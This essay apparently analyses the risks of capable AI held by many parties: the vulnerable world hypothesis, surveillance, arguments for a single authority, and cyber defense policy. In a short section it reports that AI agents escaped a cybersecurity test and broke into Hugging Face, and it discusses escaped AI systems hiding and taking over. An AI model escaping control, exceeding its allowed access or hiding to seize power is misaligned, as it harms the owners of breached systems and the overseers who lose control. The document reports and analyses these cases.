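Wars also use up the winner's resources. Suppose a holder starts with one unit of resources and fights a series of fresh rivals with one unit each. In each victory, it loses 30% of its resources and captures half of the loser's. It has 1.2 units after the first victory and 1.34 after the second, but it can never grow beyond 1.67. Even close to that size, with r = 2, it would win only 74% of its wars and have about a 5% chance of winning ten in a row.

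This limit might not hold if AI agents did most of the fighting. If each victory used up only 3% of the winner's resources, the limit would rise from 1.67 units to nearly 17, and a holder of that size would almost never lose to a rival with one unit. The winner would still need substantial resources to keep control if people resisted. Kaufman and colleagues note that empires ruling over people with strong local loyalties face frequent rebellions. The technicians who run a captured data center might also rebel.

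Newcomers have often preserved a balance of power. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that Europe escaped domination because powers from its edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept joining the contest. Conquest can also create new opponents, because pressure from an expanding empire gives tribes beyond its border a reason to organize as states.

Open-weight models make it easy for newcomers to appear. A holder that had defeated all its rivals could find the next day that thousands of other people had downloaded the same model. But Russia and the United States could restore a balance because they were large, whereas a newcomer with 1% of the victor's resources would have about a one in 10,000 chance of beating it when r = 2. Thousands of newcomers together could still be a serious threat, so a victor that wanted to feel safe would have to control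 who could buy large amounts of computing power.

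## Destructive capability in many hands and the case for one authority

A world with many equal holders could suffer a disaster even if none of them wanted to defeat the rest. A holder that wants only to cause harm doesn't need to win a series of wars, keep what it captures or survive retaliation. The danger depends on how many holders could cause mass harm and how likely each is to do so.

### How small risks add up

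Suppose that N holders could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the risk looks like this:

| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe within a year | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | about 69,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 231 |
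| 30,000 | 3% | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.7 |

The middle rows match examples in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), where the holders are molecular biologists who know how to make civilization collapse.

Small probabilities can be added together, so a holder three times as dangerous as the others counts as three holders. Sotos uses this to compare people with a malevolent superintelligence. If the superintelligence had a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, it would add about as much risk as 50,000 more people with a one-in-a-million chance each. He concludes that limiting the available weapons should come before worrying about superintelligence. But his comparison also shows that one exceptionally dangerous holder can matter more than tens of thousands of ordinary ones, so the number of holders alone is a poor guide to the risk.

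Running a capable AI model doesn't automatically make someone able to cause a catastrophe. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), an earlier paper on the same mathematical model, counts only people who could carry out the whole attack, including making the weapon and delivering it. By that standard, Sotos estimated that about two people could carry out a nuclear attack, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the weapon designs are comparatively well known.

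The formula also assumes that nobody stops an attack. If each of a million holders has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting one each year, and defenders stop 99% of attempts, the yearly risk falls from 63% to 1%. Defenders might not keep stopping that many, however, because an attacker who finds a method that works can share it.

Holders are also not independent. One attack may inspire imitators, or it may frighten governments into controls that prevent the next. Nobody knows p, either. Suppose p is equally likely to be two in a million or zero, because the attack may be impossible. The average is still one in a million, but the risk from a million holders is 43% instead of 63%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many holders there are.

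### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or gray, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have varied motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom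 defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which physicists in the 1930s discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Once the method became known, some people would use it out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. Hundreds of people could together destroy civilization by each destroying a city, without coordinating. A single group would be enough if it had a germ that could kill billions after one release.

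In another of Bostrom's examples, "safe first strike", only a few states have the weapon, but each has a strong incentive to use it. He imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived almost unharmed, so even leaders with ordinary motives would have had reason to attack.

In the formula, easy nukes increase N and a safe first strike increases p. If two states each have a 5% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Limiting a weapon to a few holders therefore does little good if they fear one another.

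### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger policing, and effective global governance. He doubts that the first two would be enough. Halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a future weapon. If that number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the attackers has only about a 5% chance of reducing them from enough to too few.

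Bostrom illustrates much stronger policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, deliberately given the Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software scans for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Even an accurate system would flag many innocent people. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people were planning mass murder, there would be 8,000 plotters. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 8 million people, or a thousand for every plotter. That might be acceptable if being flagged led only to a few questions, but not if it led to prison.

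Policing individuals would not stop governments from attacking each other, and Bostrom notes that stronger control at home may make wars between states worse. If a new weapon let a state strike first safely, preventing an attack would require an institution that could forbid all states to use the weapon and inspect them for compliance. Building either system could take years, while a new weapon might leave only days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He gives no overall judgment on whether the protection would be worth the danger.

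### Defending against AI that nobody controls

An AI system that had escaped human control could also cause mass harm. In a 2022 passage from *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, quoted by Max Ra, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that out-of-control systems would have advantages over the well-behaved AI systems that people might use to stop them. Out-of-control systems could steal resources, deceive people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts. They also would not have to get people with different goals to agree on a plan.

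People might know exactly how to start a blackout and still be unwilling to do it, which is a problem for Christiano's assumption that people can copy the strategies of hostile AI systems.

The contest success function shows how much such advantages could matter. Suppose an escaped system has 1% of the world's resources and the defenders have the rest, but each unit of the escaped system's resources counts for ten. When r = 1, the system has a 9% chance of winning, and if ten such systems escape one after another, the chance that at least one wins is 62%. When r = 2, these chances fall to 1% and about 10%, because a large lead in resources helps the defenders more when r is higher.

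Governments and large companies would probably have far more computing power than any individual, which could help them find an escaped system early. But *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that even if developers learn to make AI do what its user wants, someone may tell a system to hide, improve itself and then take over. Defenders' lead in computing power helps less if they don't know where to look for such a system.

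It is unclear whether well-behaved AI could make up for these disadvantages. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that if such AI could give defense a decisive advantage in the most important areas, the world might depend less on difficult agreements such as a pause in AI development.

### The argument for concentrated power

Some people in online AI forums conclude that concentrated power would be the lesser evil. They argue that advanced AI may let people build cheap weapons against which there is no affordable defense. Threats of retaliation work less well as more people have such weapons, and training a dangerous model gets cheaper as methods improve. Governments would therefore have to stop such AI from spreading before it became cheap, and only an authority stronger than everyone else could do that. The United States and China might act jointly as that authority,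 much as the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Everyone else could still use AI for medicine or business, through systems that refused to help make weapons.

The argument does not require rulers to be especially kind. If AI made production extremely cheap, a few rulers who cared even slightly about other people could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to themselves. Less generous rulers might want to push them aside, but would hesitate if the generous ones could retaliate with devastating weapons.

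This last step is the weakest. It relies on deterrence among the rulers after rejecting deterrence as a way to protect everyone else. The two positions are consistent if there are only a few rulers, but they leave billions of people with no recourse if those rulers stop caring about them.

### How one authority could fail

The many-holders formula also applies to one authority over many years. If a world government has a 1% chance each year of falling under a tyrant's control, the chance over a century is 63%. Bostrom warns that such a regime could end political progress by never allowing experiments that would reveal a better way to govern. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which favors a long halt to dangerous AI development, treats central control of computing power as a major risk for the same reason. A supporter of concentrated power can answer that people might one day overthrow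 a tyranny but could not reverse extinction. This answer is weaker if AI lets the tyrant detect and suppress every revolt.

Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who would be willing to destroy civilization, and that growing surveillance could radicalize more. If surveillance stopped 90% of attempts but led ten times as many people to attempt an attack, the number of successful attacks would stay the same. The size of this effect is unknown, and the main example is fictional: a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution.

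A single authority can also make honest mistakes that nobody else can correct. Suppose each government has an independent 10% chance of making a disastrous choice about a new technology. A world government would have a 10% chance of imposing that choice on everyone. With ten separate governments, there is a 65% chance that at least one makes it but almost no chance that all do. Separate governments are safer if a mistake mainly harms the country that makes it, since the others can learn from it. If any single mistake would ruin everyone, one authority is safer, provided it is no more likely to make mistakes than each separate government would be.

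The authority has to gain power before it can protect anyone, and taking power by force would mean defeating rivals who all have reason to resist. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that a company planning to destroy everyone else's AI chips would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. The company would also need employees willing to break property laws and cross borders without permission, and those employees might one day turn on it. *Pivotal act intentions* adds that a team with such a plan would feel pressure to act hastily once it had a powerful system, before competitors could stop it. An agreement between the strongest states would avoid some of these dangers, but those states would still have to trust each other and get the rest of the world to comply.

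### Whether the danger justifies the remedy

The case for one authority is much weaker if few people want to cause mass harm and fewer still can. Suppose one holder in 10,000 would try in a given year, and one in 100 of those would succeed. Then p is one in a million. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, p would rise to 50 in a million even if no more holders tried. Capable AI therefore most directly threatens the protection that a shortage of skill provides.

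Few people want to cause mass destruction, but some do. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks they would probably have used them. Materials can remain scarce even when skill does not, and better advice from an AI model would not supply them. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the bomb designer Ted Taylor, who thought a crude nuclear bomb would be simple to build for someone who already had plutonium.

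Societies also restrain violence without a single ruler. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But such restraints usually reduce violence without ending it, and even well-run states have murders. Such failures are tolerable when each crime has a few victims, but not if a single crime could kill billions.

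The case for one authority depends heavily on whether cheap weapons of this kind are possible. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He takes both possibilities seriously. William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants would probably never have seen a fire, but an inhabitant who learned enough chemistry could set the whole landscape alight.

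These examples show that a civilization could overlook such a danger, but not that ours has. Bostrom accepts that the strength of his argument for more surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance should therefore accept far smaller risks of tyranny than someone who gives it 50%.

Ćirković would rather first map which future technologies are likely to be dangerous and how they depend on one another. The world could then avoid particular lines of research without watching everybody. But the map could be dangerous too. Nielsen points out that just naming a destructive technology may help bring it about, and suggests that early warnings about AI inspired some founders of today's leading AI companies.

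### A monopoly on one capability

It may be possible to prevent anyone from using a particular weapon without controlling everything else. A comment on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that preventing, for the foreseeable future, any other AI system from gaining control of the world might be much easier than gaining control of it forever. Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. In biotechnology, for instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine for making it. That would restrict one dangerous tool while leaving most research alone.

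The Panopticon shows how hard it can be to limit such a power, because it watches everything people do in order to prevent a few acts. To make abuse harder, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system. If there are five parties, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt, and all five must agree, the chance that corrupt parties can misuse the system is 0.001%. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency, the chance that at least one blocks a necessary response is 41%. Requiring only three of the five to agree puts both risks at about 0.9%.

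A limited monopoly may be especially hard to maintain over AI, because dangerous systems run on the same computers as ordinary businesses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that better algorithms could let a growing share of existing hardware support dangerous AI activities. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a machine with about a thousandth of the original power would be enough after ten years. An authority that began by inspecting a few large data centers might eventually have to inspect small companies and private homes.

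## Measures that could favor defense

Many holders of capable AI could coexist without a single authority above them if defense were easy enough. Several measures might help even as capable AI keeps spreading. Some make attacks harder or repairs quicker, and others reduce the gain from striking first or help more of a victim's systems survive.

### Giving defenders a head start

Staged access lets chosen defenders use a new model before everyone else. It is meant to make attacks harder, because defenders can remove the flaws that are easiest to exploit before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic started Project Glasswing on this principle in April 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) described a similar program in which access grows with trust and safeguards. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing,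 OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to widen access while Anthropic kept tighter control. Google followed in September with a program for governments and trusted partners, which Flynn (2026) announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

In 2025 researchers worked out a detailed design for this, called differential access. A developer first measures which hacking tasks a model can do, on a scale from no skill to that of a well-resourced state. If the model scores like an apprentice at one kind of task and like a state at another, the developer should go by the higher score. Weak models can go to everyone. For stronger ones, the developer sorts users into tiers:

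- Makers of operating systems and security products get nearly unrestricted access, because their repairs protect many other people.
- Smaller security companies and independent researchers can use the model to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a particular target.
- Everyone else gets a version with full safeguards.

With the most dangerous models, the operator might give almost nobody access and instead use the model to test other organizations' defenses for them.

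Tiered access makes the defenders who have it targets for anyone who wants to steal it, and it can widen the gap between rich and poor organizations. If developers restrict access too much, attackers may get similar capabilities elsewhere while most defenders have nothing comparable. Attackers may not need the best models. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in April that mid-tier models were enough to do real harm.

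Withholding a model from the public also doesn't contain it while its developer tests it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. TechInformed reports that an outside assessment by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part.

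### What a head start is worth

OpenAI calls the head start the "defender's window". In its blueprint of October 21, 2026, the company describes this as a brief period when AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". In the same document, it asks governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control.

OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* had made a similar appeal on August 27. Its signatories included the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). They ask every organization to treat security as an emergency second only to critical operations. They also ask governments to pay for defending essential services, and AI companies to provide access, money and training. But the letter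 contains no deadlines or binding commitments, as TechInformed points out.

The window had partly closed by the time OpenAI published its blueprint. GLM-5.3 had been public for nearly two months, and that same day European governments were taking websites offline because of the PHP flaws. Defenders still had an advantage only because newer restricted models were better than the open ones. OpenAI's website illustrates the window with a chart of rising curves, but OpenAI's *Defense Factory* notes that the curves are neither measurements nor forecasts.

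A lead is only as valuable as the repairs that defenders make during it. Suppose that a restricted model finds all 20 flaws in a program on its first day and that the developer has fixes ready at once. Each month, some share of the systems still missing a fix install it. When the lead ends, attackers get an equally good model and find all 20 flaws too. If each fix spreads independently of the others, the chance that a given system still has at least one open flaw is:

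| Share of unfixed systems repaired each month | After a 4-month lead | After a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 72% | 15% |
| 75% | 8% | 0.1% |

At the slowest repair rate, even a seven-month lead helps very little. Defenders who repair half of the unfixed systems each month benefit greatly from three more months, but they would benefit even more from raising their repair rate to 75%. The table also overstates how well defenders would do, because it assumes that attackers learn nothing until the lead ends. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is, as it did in the attacks on Firefox.

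### Faster repair

Defenders still have work to do after they find flaws. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how more than 250 people used AI to search for and fix flaws in over 100 of the company's service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. But 37% of the findings were duplicates, and the team had to work out who was responsible for each affected system. Follow-up checks also showed that some patches engineers had added to the code were not running on OpenAI's machines.

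OpenAI had to undo 0.53% of its fixes. That rate is usually acceptable for a website, but a hospital that installed 1,000 fixes would have to reverse about five of them, possibly after equipment had stopped working. Few hospitals could spare 250 people for the work. OpenAI also sells the tools it used, so it has an interest in presenting the results favorably.

Governments could shorten repair times by setting deadlines and paying for the staff to meet them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research center CSIS, recommends using the most advanced models to find flaws and sharing general-purpose patches openly. Sharing patches saves every organization from repeating the same work, but it also lets attackers study them, so it helps most when users can install them immediately. Where installing a patch would interrupt an essential service, the open letter recommends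 other protections. A water company might block outside connections to a vulnerable pump controller until it can safely shut down the pump and install the patch.

Faster repair also reduces what a surprise attack can achieve. In an earlier example, a rival that fixed a fifth of its remaining flaws each month cut a holder's stock of ten attacks to about five in three months. Fixing half each month would leave about one, but would also give the holder more reason to use its attacks early.

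### Software with fewer flaws

Formal verification makes attacks harder by preventing flaws in software. Programmers specify what a program must and must not do, then produce a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. A computer can check the proof. People have verified small programs such as seL4, the core of an operating system, but the method took too much work for most software. Brockman argues in *The Defender's Window* that AI's skill at mathematical proofs could make it practical. OpenAI, where Brockman is president, is also training models to write more secure code.

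This could make flaws eventually run out, which must happen for defenders to win in the long run in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But removing only some of the flaws helps surprisingly little. In the earlier 20-flaw example, an attack almost always succeeds when each side finds half of the flaws. Reducing the number of flaws to ten still leaves the attacker a 94% chance of success, and reducing it to two leaves a 44% chance.

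A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. A payroll program proven to pay whomever the manager approves would still pay a thief who had stolen the manager's password. According to Brockman, the agents that broke into Hugging Face used leaked account credentials as well as previously unknown flaws.

### Different models and systems

Using a variety of models and systems makes it less likely that a single flaw will disable everything. In an earlier example, splitting a holder's sites between two models cut the chance of losing them all from 5% to about 0.3%, but it also raised the chance of a fatal flaw in at least one model from 5% to nearly 10%. Diversity therefore helps a power company that can keep running on half its systems, but it may hurt a company that stores the same secrets on both halves, because an intruder needs to break into only one.

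Whole countries can depend too heavily on one supplier. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, imagines liberal democracies doing 80% of their AI work with models that China indirectly controls and that run commands on the democracies' servers. Saxe wants American companies to compete by releasing stronger open-weight models. That would reduce dependence on China, but if one American model became just as dominant, a flaw in it could be equally damaging.

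Defenders are safer when they find the same flaws as attackers, so a defender with access to a restricted model should also run the popular open models. This fits the open letter's advice to use cheaper models for broad coverage and the best models for the hardest problems.

### Help for defenders with few resources

Most criminals who attack small organizations want money, so modest security improvements can protect a clinic or a school by making attacks unprofitable. Suppose an automated attack costs $50, has a 2% chance of success and earns $5,000 if it succeeds. The attacker makes an average profit of $50. If better passwords and prompt updates reduce the chance of success to 0.5%, the attacker loses $25 on average. That loss would not deter a state that wanted to cause a blackout regardless of the cost.

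Some improvements now take very little time. Brockman used a publicly available model to check a simple personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. A hospital's systems are much harder to fix, because they include old equipment that must keep working and accounts whose owners may have left.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidized AI, training and support for water utilities, local governments, community banks and others with limited resources. If 100,000 organizations shared this equally, each would get $10,000 worth. OpenAI wants recipients to use the subsidized access within six months. They will need protection for much longer, and some may become paying customers. OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only with training and support, which it is testing with MS-ISAC, an organization that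 helps American public bodies share information about cyberattacks.

Many small organizations could not run these tools even with training, so OpenAI also plans to reach them through companies that manage security for many clients. TechInformed warns that this shifts much of the oversight risk to those companies. A provider with remote control of 500 clinics' computers can repair them all quickly, but an intruder who takes over the provider gains the same control.

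### When defense alarms a rival

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a general case for measures like these in a 2023 essay. He called for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving a central authority more power over them. Besides secure software, his examples include vaccines, air filtering and tools that help people judge information. If such protection were cheap and widely available, there would be less need for mass surveillance or a single ruler.

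The 2026 essay about Countryland and Nationplace criticizes a "naive" version of this idea, in which inventing more defensive tools is enough to bring peace. It accepts that such tools can help against a lone terrorist with a biological weapon, since everyone else is clearly the defender. But between rival states, either side might attack first, and a shield can make attacking safer.

Missile defense is the standard example of a defensive measure that can encourage attack. Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, a surprise attack would destroy 95% of the victim's missiles, and one state builds interceptors that can stop 50. If its rival fires all its missiles first, 950 still get through. If the state with interceptors strikes first, its rival has only 50 missiles left, and the interceptors can stop them all. The interceptors therefore protect that state far better from retaliation than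 from a first strike, which gives its rival reason to build more missiles or to attack before the interceptors are ready. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972 partly because of this danger.

A state could create the same problem by secretly fixing its own software while keeping its knowledge of flaws in a rival's systems for a later attack. Staged access can look similar to a rival if one country's companies and allies get a powerful model months earlier. Publishing the fixes would reduce the danger because they would protect the rival too. Offline backups ease a rivalry if both sides have them, since neither can disable the other for long, but if only one side has them, they mainly protect it from retaliation.

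A new defense improves the compound balance if it makes each side better off waiting than attacking. The essay argues that diplomacy may sometimes do this more reliably than technology. For example, Countryland might be safer allying with Stateground than relying on its own walls.

### Release widely, release later or restrict

Saxe argues that advanced cyber capabilities should be widely available, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before anyone uses it. Defenders may also gain more from AI than attackers do, since skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization without it. Attackers tend to avoid closed models, where the developer can catch them, and open models are only a few months behind. Restricting closed models therefore mostly hurts defenders. Saxe admits that stronger American open models would help some attackers,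 but considers dependence on Chinese models much more dangerous.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made an older and broader argument for openness in a 2023 essay. He warned that if only a few companies and governments could fully use powerful AI, they would gain enormous power over everyone else. He thought society would be safer if many people could study the technology and use it to defend themselves.

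The case for wide release assumes that defenders will adopt the same tools as attackers quickly and do at least as well with them. That case would look much weaker if successful attacks rose after each open release and stayed high, especially against organizations that used the same models to defend themselves. Saxe wrote in July 2026 that no crisis had appeared, and breaches rose sharply three months later. This counts somewhat against the argument, though nobody knows how much of the rise came from open models. A weapon that let one person kill millions before anyone could respond would be stronger evidence against Howard's view, because more defenders would not help.

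People who favor delaying a model's release expect attackers to benefit first and defenders to benefit more in the end. They assume that defenders can make most of the important repairs during the delay and that attackers won't get an equally good model before it ends. No single developer can guarantee the latter, as Z.ai showed by releasing GLM-5.3.

If the delay did much to help defenders, organizations with early access should have suffered fewer break-ins after GLM-5.3 appeared than similar organizations without early access. Firefox is a discouraging case because attacks on it still succeeded after months of repairs, though more might have succeeded without the repairs.

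*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects several reasons for restricting open-weight models but leaves the wider question of release policy open. Early polling suggests experts increasingly think AI may favor attackers, at least in the short term. Zhang also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer can release a withheld model later but can't undo a premature release.

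The case for restricting access depends on two assumptions, that attackers would gain more from access than defenders would and that governments and developers can keep equally capable models away from attackers. For hacking, GLM-5.3 is strong evidence against the second assumption, and Saxe doubts that the United States and China would cooperate closely enough to make it hold. The first assumption would look doubtful if ordinary organizations that defended themselves with open models suffered fewer breaches than similar organizations that did not.

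The balance between offense and defense may differ from one capability to another. A software company can ship a fix within days, but nobody can protect billions of people from a new virus that quickly. A developer might therefore release a model that is good at finding software flaws but remove its knowledge of how to make dangerous viruses. This would work only if users couldn't restore that knowledge by training the model further.
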